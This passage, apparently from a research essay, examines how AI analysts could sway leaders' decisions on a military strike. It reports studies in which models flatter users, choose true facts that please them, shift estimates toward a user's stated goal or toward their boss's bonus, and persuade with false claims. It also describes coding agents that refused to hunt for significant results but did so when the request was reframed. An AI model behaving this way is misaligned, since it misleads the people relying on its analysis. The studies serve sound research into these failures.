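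The honest report was worth 20 and is now worth nothing, though nobody has altered or hidden it. It would take a second honest contrary report, with errors independent of the first, to lower the leader's estimate to 27% and stop the strike. In general, the honest contrary reports have to outnumber the confirmations.

The damage depends on his mistake about the agreeable system. That system would give the same report whatever the factory made, so its report contains no information about the factory. If he knew that, he would stay at 60% after hearing it, and the honest report would affect his decision as before.

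Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a more general version of this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They considered users who reason perfectly from the evidence but don't know that a chatbot picks its examples to fit their current guesses. These users become increasingly confident in their initial guesses, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

They also tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 from further examples supplied by a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-5.1). The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a decision about war. More people in the random group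 also dropped out before rating their final confidence.

A prime minister who suspects flattery is safer, but he can still end up confident and wrong. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot that flattered him in some share of its replies. When every reply was flattery, users who believed the chatbot was impartial reached 99% confidence in a falsehood in half of the conversations. With a chatbot that really was impartial, they almost never did. Users who knew the chatbot might flatter them, and tried to work out how often, made this mistake much less often. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattery, they still made it more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, they noticed the flattery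 and stopped trusting the chatbot.

So for a wary leader, a system that agrees with him too often may be more dangerous than one that always agrees. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could mention only true facts but chose the ones that pleased the user. Wary users were even more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Checking an agreeable system's reports for false statements would miss much of the problem.

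### Answer shopping among honest systems

A leader can get the answer he wants even if every system he consults is honest. Suppose that the factory makes pesticide and that each system is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. The chance that at least one system wrongly reports nerve agent is 20% with one system, 49% with three and 67% with five. (The chance that all of them get it right is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each system, and the rest is the chance that at least one does not.)

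The table also shows the resulting loss for the prime minister who starts at 60%, both if he bombs whenever any system reports nerve agent and if he follows the majority of systems.

| Systems consulted | Chance that at least one wrongly confirms | Average cost if he bombs on any confirmation | Average cost if he follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 49% | 20 | 10 |
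| 5 | 67% | 27 | 6 |

With three systems, answer shopping leaves him no better off than consulting one would, and he loses the improvement the other two could have brought. As he adds more systems, at least one will nearly always confirm his view, and his loss rises towards 40, which is what it would be with no analyst.

Bombing on the strength of one confirmation is rational if he asks two systems and they disagree, because their reports cancel out and his estimate returns to 60%. But if he asks three and two report pesticide, bombing is a mistake.

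Answer shopping can also mislead people who hear the answer second-hand. A minister who starts at 60% and sees one report of nerve agent becomes 86% sure if she thinks it is the only one. If she knows the prime minister asked five systems and would show her any report that agreed with him, she should be only 69% sure. The report is identical in both cases, so she can't judge it without knowing how many systems he asked.

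### When the systems share their errors

Real AI systems do not make independent errors. If five systems always made the same mistakes, the chance of finding one that wrongly confirmed would stay at 20%, so consulting more of them to get a confirmation would be pointless, but an honest second opinion would be worthless too. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding more can fall very quickly.

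Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how few independent votes a group of AI models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard survey-sampling formula divides the number of models by one plus the correlation times the number of other models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes.

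A model counts as "wrong" here when it disagrees with the majority of 100 human readers, which isn't clearly an error when the sentence is ambiguous. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a separate test with fixed right answers.

Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how similar the models are, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. All three errors therefore contain the same outcome, and would be correlated even if the forecasts had little in common. Spiro also tested older models.

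Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them.

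AI models still disagree enough for a determined leader to find one that gives the answer they want. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the majority was right on only 84.3%. So on about one question in seven, the majority was wrong but at least one model was right. A leader could use such disagreement to escape a correct report or to discover that the majority is mistaken.

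Shared errors also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If five systems with independent errors all reported nerve agent, the prime minister could raise his confidence that it was nerve agent from 60% to 99.9%. If shared errors made the five reports worth only two independent ones, he should raise it only to about 96%.

### Why a leader may sensibly choose a like-minded adviser

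The leader who was 90% sure had no use for an even-handed analyst who was right 80% of the time. He may have more use for an adviser who usually agrees with him. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The value of biased information* (1985) that a rational decision-maker will sometimes seek out sources biased toward his own view, even when their advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear.

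Opposition from an ally can change a leader's mind because it is surprising. Suppose the prime minister has a hawkish adviser who almost always favours strikes. If the factory makes nerve agent, the adviser opposes the strike only 1% of the time. If it makes pesticide, he opposes it 30% of the time. He is much less accurate than the AI analyst about harmless factories, but his objection cuts the odds that the factory makes nerve agent by a factor of 30. The prime minister's estimate of that probability falls from 90% to 23%, which is low enough to call off the strike. The hawk is worth about 2 to this leader, and the even-handed analyst is worth nothing. To a leader who is only 60% sure the factory makes nerve agent, the hawk is worth 11 and the analyst 20.

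Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this reasoning to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning of harm that a neutral adviser cannot give, and that this warning matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

None of this justifies an agreeable system. A system that never objects is useless, because the hawk's value comes from his occasional objections. But it is hard to tell the hawk from such a system, because he would object in only about 4% of the cases that this prime minister brings him. There is a 45% chance that he would not object once in 20 consultations.

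Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work with a simple model that shows why a leader may ignore an opponent's advice. In their model, the adviser knows something about a project that the leader doesn't, but can only recommend for or against it, and recommends whatever suits him.

In this invented example, the prime minister expects to gain 40 from a strike, but a hidden effect that only his adviser can see could raise or lower that gain by up to 100. An adviser with the same aims objects only when the hidden effect is worse than minus 40, which is when the prime minister would lose by striking. This advice raises the prime minister's expected gain from 40 to 49. Advice from someone with no stake either way raises it to 45. An adviser who expects to lose 30 from a strike objects so readily that the prime minister still expects to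 gain 5 by striking after hearing an objection, so he ignores it.

A truthful adviser avoids this problem by reporting the hidden effect itself. If the AI analyst reports an effect of minus 50, the prime minister can do the sum himself, and he gets the full 49 whether or not anyone at the company that built the system shares his aims. But he has to believe that the analyst is truthful. If he suspects that the supplier built its dislike of military force into the system, he will discount the analyst's objections as he would an opponent's.

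Leaders also choose advisers to help them persuade other people. In a second version of the model, the strike needs approval from a sceptical parliament. Letterie and Swank found that the leader may then do better with an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, even though he learns less from that adviser. A prime minister who needs parliament's approval therefore has a reason to consult an AI analyst that parliament trusts, because support from a system known to agree with him would do little to persuade it.

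### How diverging interests blur advice

An adviser who wants something different from the leader may be unable to convey what he knows, even when both would gain if he could. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. The adviser's report affects the two only through the leader's decision, the leader can't verify it, and each knows what the other wants. Under these conditions, the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and the advice can be more informative when the two want similar things.

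Suppose the factory could hold anything from 0 to 100 tonnes of nerve agent, with every amount equally likely. The prime minister wants a response that fits the true amount. His adviser wants one that fits 10 tonnes more. If the prime minister took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 10 to each of them. The prime minister would expect this and subtract 10, so the adviser would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

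The adviser can credibly report only "under 30 tonnes" or "over 30 tonnes". The prime minister responds to these as if there were 15 or 65 tonnes, the middle of each range. At exactly 30 tonnes, the adviser would like him to respond as if there were 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the adviser has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. He could credibly distinguish three ranges if he wanted a response that fitted only 5 tonnes more than the true amount, but he could convey nothing if he wanted one that fitted 25 tonnes more.

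An adviser whom the leader knows to be truthful can simply report 42 tonnes. This is probably the largest advantage a truthful AI analyst could offer. But if the prime minister can't tell an honest system from a slanted one, he will treat its exact figure as he would the human adviser's.

An adviser who cannot lie can also fall short of full honesty by withholding information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have a separate family of models for such advisers. An AI analyst that reported only true facts but left out the ones its user disliked would fit those models without being truthful.

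Adding advisers can make each of them less candid. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. In the model, an adviser who exaggerates risks pushing the leader further than he wants. When the leader hears from two people, each report influences her less, so exaggerating is safer. She may therefore do best to drop the loyal adviser to keep the expert honest. If the expert's aims are too far from hers, she should replace him with the loyal adviser, which may be why new leaders dismiss competent officials.

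A machine that is truthful whatever the leader does would not need this kind of management. But by the same logic, it might make the human advisers around it exaggerate more, since each would have less effect on the decision.

### What the calculation leaves out

The prime minister can't know that his analyst is right 80% of the time. Decisions about bombing factories are rare, and a record of eight correct reports out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 97%. He may also have based his 60% estimate on the same intercepted calls that the analyst used. If so, a confirming report repeats evidence he has already counted, and he should not become 86% sure. The calculation also assumes that he updates his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and that the available AI systems are fixed. The weight people actually give to advice and the competition between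 AI suppliers would both affect the result.

He usually has more than two options. Suppose he could send inspectors first, which would mean a loss of 25 from the delay, and then be certain of choosing correctly. Without a report, the leader who is 90% sure would still bomb, because his expected loss is only 10. After an honest contrary report he is 69% sure, bombing has an expected loss of 31, and he sends the inspectors. The report can therefore make him delay the strike even though it could not have made him abandon it. Similarly, the leader whom the agreeable system misled would bomb at 86%, but the honest report brings him back to 60%, where inspecting has a lower expected loss than bombing.

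The calculation also assumes that he cares only about harm to the country. Suppose he has publicly promised the strike, and breaking that promise would add a loss equivalent to 50. His estimate starts at 60%, and an honest contrary report lowers it to 27%. Bombing now has an expected loss of 73, while calling it off has an expected loss of 77, which is 27 plus 50 for the broken promise. He therefore bombs even though he believes the report. If the same report had arrived before he made the promise, it would have stopped him.

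## Whether leaders would heed a machine more than a person

The calculation above assumed that the prime minister gives each report the weight its accuracy deserves. People rarely do this, and they may treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. The evidence about leaders is indirect. Researchers have run relevant experiments with army cadets, mayors, city councillors and development officials, but none gave a head of government an AI analyst's report.

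### How much weight people give to advice

In the standard advice experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the adviser, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the prime minister first guesses that the factory holds 80 tonnes of nerve agent. His analyst reports 20 tonnes, and he settles on 65. He has moved his estimate 15 tonnes out of the 60 between his first guess and the analyst's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if he ignored the analyst and 1 if he adopted the analyst's figure.

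People usually give advice too little weight. They tend to move much less than halfway toward the adviser's opinion, even when the adviser knows as much as they do and averaging the two opinions would bring them closer to the truth. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compare a measure of the same form with the ideal weight. If the two estimates have independent errors, the ideal weight is the square of the person's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If the prime minister is typically wrong by 20 tonnes and the analyst by 10, the ideal weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, and his final estimate should be 32 tonnes. A weight of 0.25 would be right only if the analyst were typically wrong by about 35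 tonnes. A low weight can therefore be reasonable, just as a leader with good grounds for being 90% sure could sensibly ignore a contrary report.

A small difference in how much weight a leader gives a report can change his decision. In the earlier example, an honest contrary report should lower the prime minister's confidence from 60% to 27%, and he calls off the strike if his confidence falls below 50%. If he moves only a quarter of the way, to 52%, he orders the strike, but if he moves a third of the way, to 49%, he calls it off. So a leader who trusted machines only slightly more than people might heed a machine where he would have overruled a person. But a leader who starts at 70% would have to move 60% of the way to get below 50%, so a slight preference for machines would not change his decision.

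### When the adviser is an algorithm

People make two opposite mistakes with machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion as rejecting its recommendations in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

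In laboratory experiments, people often give a numerical estimate more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm. But after they watch an algorithm make a mistake, they tend to lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, even if the algorithm is still the better forecaster. Even a truthful AI analyst will sometimes be wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that it will make at least one mistake in its first ten reports. A leader who relies on it heavily at first might therefore stop listening to it within months.

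Trusting a machine too much or too little can be deadly in war. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into obvious errors, and their cases include air defence incidents in the US Army and Navy. An example of the opposite mistake, aversion, occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

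For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to study how people's response to AI advice varies with their knowledge of AI. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader who has had one briefing on AI may therefore be more likely to over-rely on it than one who has never used it.

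Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft from the shapes of its wings and tail. In most trials they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The cadets could then keep their first answer or change it.

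The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, which is not a statistically significant difference. What they had heard about testing mattered more. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested, but in only 4.6% when it was not. (A summary table in the paper gives an overall switching rate about twice as high, so these levels are less certain than the comparisons.)

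Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had about an 8% chance of changing their answer to follow it, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also took the test three years later and were much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing.

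The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 44% figure probably overstates their resistance. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total, so it seems to include many in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets had ten seconds to classify an aircraft and no policy to defend, and nobody would blame them for changing their minds. Their situation had little in common with that of a prime minister who has wanted a strike for months. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that military personnel will defer to a machine because it is a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how far to use it.

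### Politicians and officials with evidence they dislike

Experiments on elected leaders have mostly used research findings rather than AI advice. The most encouraging results come from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, especially larger ones, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a second, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters to taxpayers work raised the probability that their municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points.

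The result shows that information can change what a government does as well as what its leader believes. But it was an easy test. Reminder letters are a simple policy, and few mayors can have staked their reputations on not sending them. Vivalt and Coville report that the mayors also received template letters, which made it easier to act on the evidence. According to a brief from Columbia Business School, the researchers reached the mayors through Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, so an organization the mayors knew had introduced the evidence. Even under these conditions, the information changed the outcome in only about one municipality in ten.

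Danish researchers tested what happens when evidence contradicts a politician's views. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 responded. In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools and had to say which school did better. The figures were fictitious, but only one answer was right. One school satisfied 84% of its parents and the other 75%. The councillors had to work out these percentages themselves.

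When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought about private provision of public services. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled "public" and "private". In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% answered correctly when the result suited their views, but only 38% to 61% did when it was most at odds with them.

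More evidence did little to help councillors read unwelcome figures correctly. In a third experiment, they compared public and private providers of rehabilitation after injuries, using one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the result became better at reading it, while those who disliked it hardly improved. It grew by roughly as much when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant. Ordinary Danes misread unwelcome figures about as badly as the politicians did, though extra evidence did not clearly widen the gap among them.

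An AI analyst could prevent some of these errors by doing the arithmetic. A councillor who reads "the private school did better, 84% to 75%" can hardly get the comparison wrong, though he can still decide that parents' satisfaction is a poor measure of a school. Similarly, a clear report on the factory would stop the prime minister from misreading a table of chemical imports, but he could still insist that the customs records are forged.

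Christensen and Moynihan found that making people justify their evaluation of the evidence reduced bias among voters, especially those most interested in politics, but politicians resisted this intervention. Politically interested voters behaved less like politicians than other voters did, so the researchers suspect that politicians learn on the job to stick to their positions, rather than being stubborn before they enter politics. They call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, a leader who has spent 30 years in politics may be harder to persuade than the cadets or members of the public in the AI experiments.

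Vivalt and Coville tested officials who work further from elections. They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organizations. Each person predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results that were, at random, two percentage points higher or lower than that prediction, and then predicted again.

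The odds that people moved more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high when the news was good. People also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville estimated that, after six studies, a typical respondent would expect an effect about 9% larger than the evidence justified and would be too sure of it. They found no significant differences in these biases between policymakers and researchers, but the policymakers started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes. The measurements were noisy, since only 55% of the estimated weights fell between 0 and 1, where they should normally lie.

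An honest analyst would be less useful to a leader who ignores how precise the evidence is. In the earlier calculation, labelling reports as strong or weak helped a confident leader because he followed only the strong ones. But Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Nakajima (2021) similarly found that American education officials preferred larger studies, though they had no preference between experiments and observational studies. A leader might therefore take more account of "this rests on one intercepted call" than of "low confidence".

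### An AI that out-argued champion debaters

The strongest evidence that people heed machines more than humans comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers are at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

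The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI did so by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points on political issues. In a separate experiment, it raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

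The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much they changed people's minds.

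Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when a larger share of the claims was false. In these conversations, a truthful system would have had no clear advantage over one that made things up. If a prime minister is similarly poor at spotting false claims, an AI system using them to argue for the strike could persuade him as effectively as an honest one arguing against it.

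### Why a committed leader may be harder to persuade

The participants in these experiments were volunteers who were paid to have the conversation. A head of government may give the factory only ten minutes and read a summary written by someone else. The AI's advantage came from writing a great deal very quickly, which is of little use when the reader has time for one page.

Participants also heard only the AI's side of the argument. A prime minister can ask his defence minister to reply, and the minister can use an AI system to write the reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides can use the best systems, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions those systems will argue for. A leader's staff can also check an AI's claims, which the participants had little chance to do. This should help a truthful system if the staff do the checking and are willing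 to report what they find.

Survey participants lose nothing by moving a slider, whereas a prime minister who has publicly promised the strike may go ahead even if he believes the report. The donation experiment is more relevant because participants gave up real money, but none of them had to break a public promise or admit they had been wrong.

The AI's lead over human persuaders also depended a little on what participants already knew. It was 7.0 points among those who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI also led among participants who initially opposed the position. Of these, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. People without a public position to defend can evidently change sides after one conversation.

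When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This decline matters less for a decision the prime minister will make tonight than for a three-year war, in which an analyst would probably have to keep making the case while other advisers made theirs.

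The AI in these experiments was also instructed to persuade. A truthful analyst reports the evidence on both sides and says how uncertain it is, which may well be less persuasive. Officials could tell it to argue its conclusions as forcefully as possible, but a leader who knew they had done so would have good reason to distrust it. If a system can persuade people of almost anything, the fact that it persuaded him is little evidence that its conclusion is true.

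The Danish and British results seem to conflict, since more information made politicians diverge but made members of the public easier to persuade. However, the experiments differ too much to compare directly. The councillors had to interpret a table about a subject on which they probably held public positions, whereas the British participants could ask questions and get answers. Either the conversation or the councillors' commitment to their positions may explain the different results. An experiment in which politicians discussed unwelcome evidence with an AI system would help to separate the two explanations.

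### Reasons to heed a machine more, or less

A leader may suspect that his intelligence chief is protecting himself or seeking a bigger budget. He has no such reason to doubt an AI analyst, which has no career to advance. None of these experiments tested whether this difference makes leaders more likely to heed an AI. Cadets treated the human and the AI almost alike, but the "human analyst" was only a label on a screen, with no real person who stood to gain from the answer.

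The machine could also have a better record to show. Officials can test an AI system on thousands of past questions with known answers and publish its score, while a human analyst would need several lifetimes to answer that many. The cadets' results partly support this, because the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser. But they read only a sentence about testing and saw no actual record. A real score would also go out of date whenever someone retrained the system, and good results on old questions about harvests or elections may be a poor guide to how well it can identify a nerve-agent plant.

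An AI analyst is also available at any hour, and a minister can ask it the same thing six ways and get a patient answer each time. Of the machine's advantages, this is the closest to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and it worked with ordinary people. Whether it would work with a leader depends partly on whether he asks to learn or to find a wording that gets the answer he wants.

How the analyst uses that time also matters. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from the research organization Forethought, proposes that an AI adviser should point out when a decision is unusually important, suggest options the user has missed and disagree openly but briefly. In the note's four test scenarios, current chatbots usually went straight into detailed analysis without questioning how the user was making the decision. The draft rules also tell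 the AI not to reframe a question if it expects the user to find this frustrating. They allow it to challenge the user more when the stakes are high, but an adviser that tries not to annoy a stubborn leader could easily say too little to him. The note offers no evidence on whether leaders would listen.

A human adviser has standing that a machine lacks. An intelligence chief can ask for a private meeting, warn the cabinet or resign, and the leader has to consider how each would look. When an AI analyst objects, the leader can close the program. None of the experiments tested this difference either, because their human advisers had no power over the people they advised.

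Personal trust may be an even larger advantage for humans. Leaders often listen to people who stood beside them in a previous crisis or stayed loyal during a bad election. All the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the experiments did not test whether an AI could out-argue a trusted friend. The researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A prime minister might come to trust an AI analyst after years of good advice, but if officials replaced it, he would have to build that trust again with the new one.

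Finally, a leader can dismiss the machine as biased by its maker. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, which suggests that people do not automatically discount machines. But such a label doesn't name the company that built the system, and the leader may already be quarrelling with that company over a contract. He can tell his cabinet that the people who built the system oppose his foreign policy, without showing that the analysis of the factory is wrong, and his ministers may have no quick way to check whether that opposition affected the report. None of these experiments tested how much such an accusation would reduce a leader's or his cabinet's trust in the system.

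## How the same AI system can come to agree with its user

A prime minister who dislikes his AI analyst's reports can replace the system, but he may not need to. The same system can give a more agreeable report on the factory if someone rewords the question, mentions what the prime minister hopes to find, or changes the line in its instructions about whom it works for. The person who makes the change may not intend to influence the report.

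Six things can shift a system's conclusions. Anyone who types a question controls its wording and can mention a goal. The officials who run the system decide whom it reports to, which documents it receives and what standing instructions it follows. Further training usually requires technical staff at the agency or the supplier. Rewording a question affects one answer, while retraining can affect every later answer.

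### The wording of the question

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave an AI model summaries of study statistics and collected 480 responses on what the results showed. One summary described a real effect, another described an apparent effect that had a different cause, a third described a solid finding of no effect, and a fourth described a study too small to settle the matter. They either asked neutrally, pleaded for complete honesty, told the model to be "brutally critical" or told it to search for any sign of a meaningful result. They never asked it to state anything false.

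With the neutral request, the model described the real effect correctly all 30 times. When Balani and Panda told it to be brutally critical, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect 29 times out of 30. It gave reasons to distrust the figures it had, such as the sample size, but didn't invent new ones. A prime minister who asks for everything wrong with the customs records might similarly be told that sound records are worthless.

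Pressure did not always produce the answer the user wanted. When the model had to search the small study for good news, it usually declined to claim an effect. But it described the study as good evidence of no effect, which the data could not show either. An AI judge marked all 30 of these responses as wrong.

The model's tone changed more often than its conclusions. When it had to look for good news in the solid finding of no effect, it reached the right conclusion every time, but the judge found the tone slanted in 90% of responses. A leader who skims a report may remember its tone better than its conclusion.

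An AI system that refuses a direct request may comply with an indirect one. Balani and Panda describe an experiment in which Asher and colleagues (2026) pressed two AI coding agents to find significant results in four political science datasets where there was little or nothing to find. The agents refused direct requests as scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one analysis after another and produced inflated results. An official who asks how dangerous the factory could possibly be may likewise have more success than one who demands the words "nerve agent". His question is legitimate, since governments need to consider the worst case, but he misleads the cabinet if he presents the answer as the analyst's best estimate.

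A changed answer is not always sycophancy. *BASIL*, a 2025 paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that a user's statement may contain real evidence. If the prime minister adds that his ambassador saw workers in protective suits, an honest analyst should take that into account. A test that isolates sycophancy therefore has to keep the evidence the same.

### The goal the user mentions

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) kept the data the same and changed only the user's goal. They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the true effect. Merging eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, for an average rise of about 4.2%. The rises built up slowly amid much random variation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. A competent analysis that averaged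 over the whole period after the merger would find a rise of about 2%.

Allen and Peterson tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model received the data, a tool for running code and one of three requests. The neutral request began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." In the second, the user wanted to "show that" hospitals raised prices, and in the third, that they did not. Allen and Peterson collected 2,160 responses, half of them on the same data relabelled as shops and their revenue.

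The models that were most accurate with the neutral request generally shifted their estimates most. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply towards zero when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. When the user wanted to show a rise, the better models tended to raise their estimates. The paper charts the size of each model's shift but does not list the figures. The overall pattern was much the same with the shops.

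Allen and Peterson call this goal-conditioned analytical sycophancy, in which the analysis shifts towards an outcome the user wants but has not claimed is true. They suggest that a model that sees several defensible ways to analyse the data has more ways to reach the desired answer. For example, few models noticed that the price rises built up gradually. Those that did were mostly strong models whose user wanted to show a rise, and noticing this can make the estimate larger. The method was correct, so a reviewer who checked only one of these reports might find nothing wrong.

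One objection is that a user who wants to "show" something may be asking for a one-sided case, like the one a barrister makes for a client. Allen and Peterson reply that this could justify a sympathetic presentation but not a different estimate. Their reply is convincing for intelligence, because the prime minister needs to know what the factory makes before anyone writes his speech about it.

The evidence that better models shift more is weaker than the evidence that models shift at all, because it rests on a comparison of 14 models, and a model that finds no price rise under the neutral request cannot drop that finding under pressure. Human analysts also disagree about the same data. Allen and Peterson describe an experiment in which 29 research teams analysed one dataset and reached answers ranging from a slight reduction in the odds of an event to nearly a tripling.

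### Whom the system reports to

In those experiments the user at least hinted at the answer he wanted. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a system would favour its boss's interests when nobody asked it to.

They had AI models advise a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals on whether to cut a research programme or postpone a marketing campaign. Either step would raise this year's operating income by $75,000 or $80,000 but would probably reduce later sales. They also told the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the forecast was $30,000 below that target, so either step could win him the bonus. In the other half, it was already $40,000 above the target.

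Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and the request named the same recipient. The evidence about each investment was identical for all three recipients, and every model was told to be objective and consider long-term value. Eight models from eight companies completed 5,757 trials.

When the bonus was at stake, models increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget if they reported to the chief executive, 4.3 points if they reported to the auditor, and 3.5 points if they reported to the board. Some increase may be reasonable, because a company about to miss a target has a reason to save money. For that reason, So and Imas took the gap between the chief executive and the auditor as the effect of the reporting line. The gap was 3.8 points, or less than $3,000 on a budget of $75,000.

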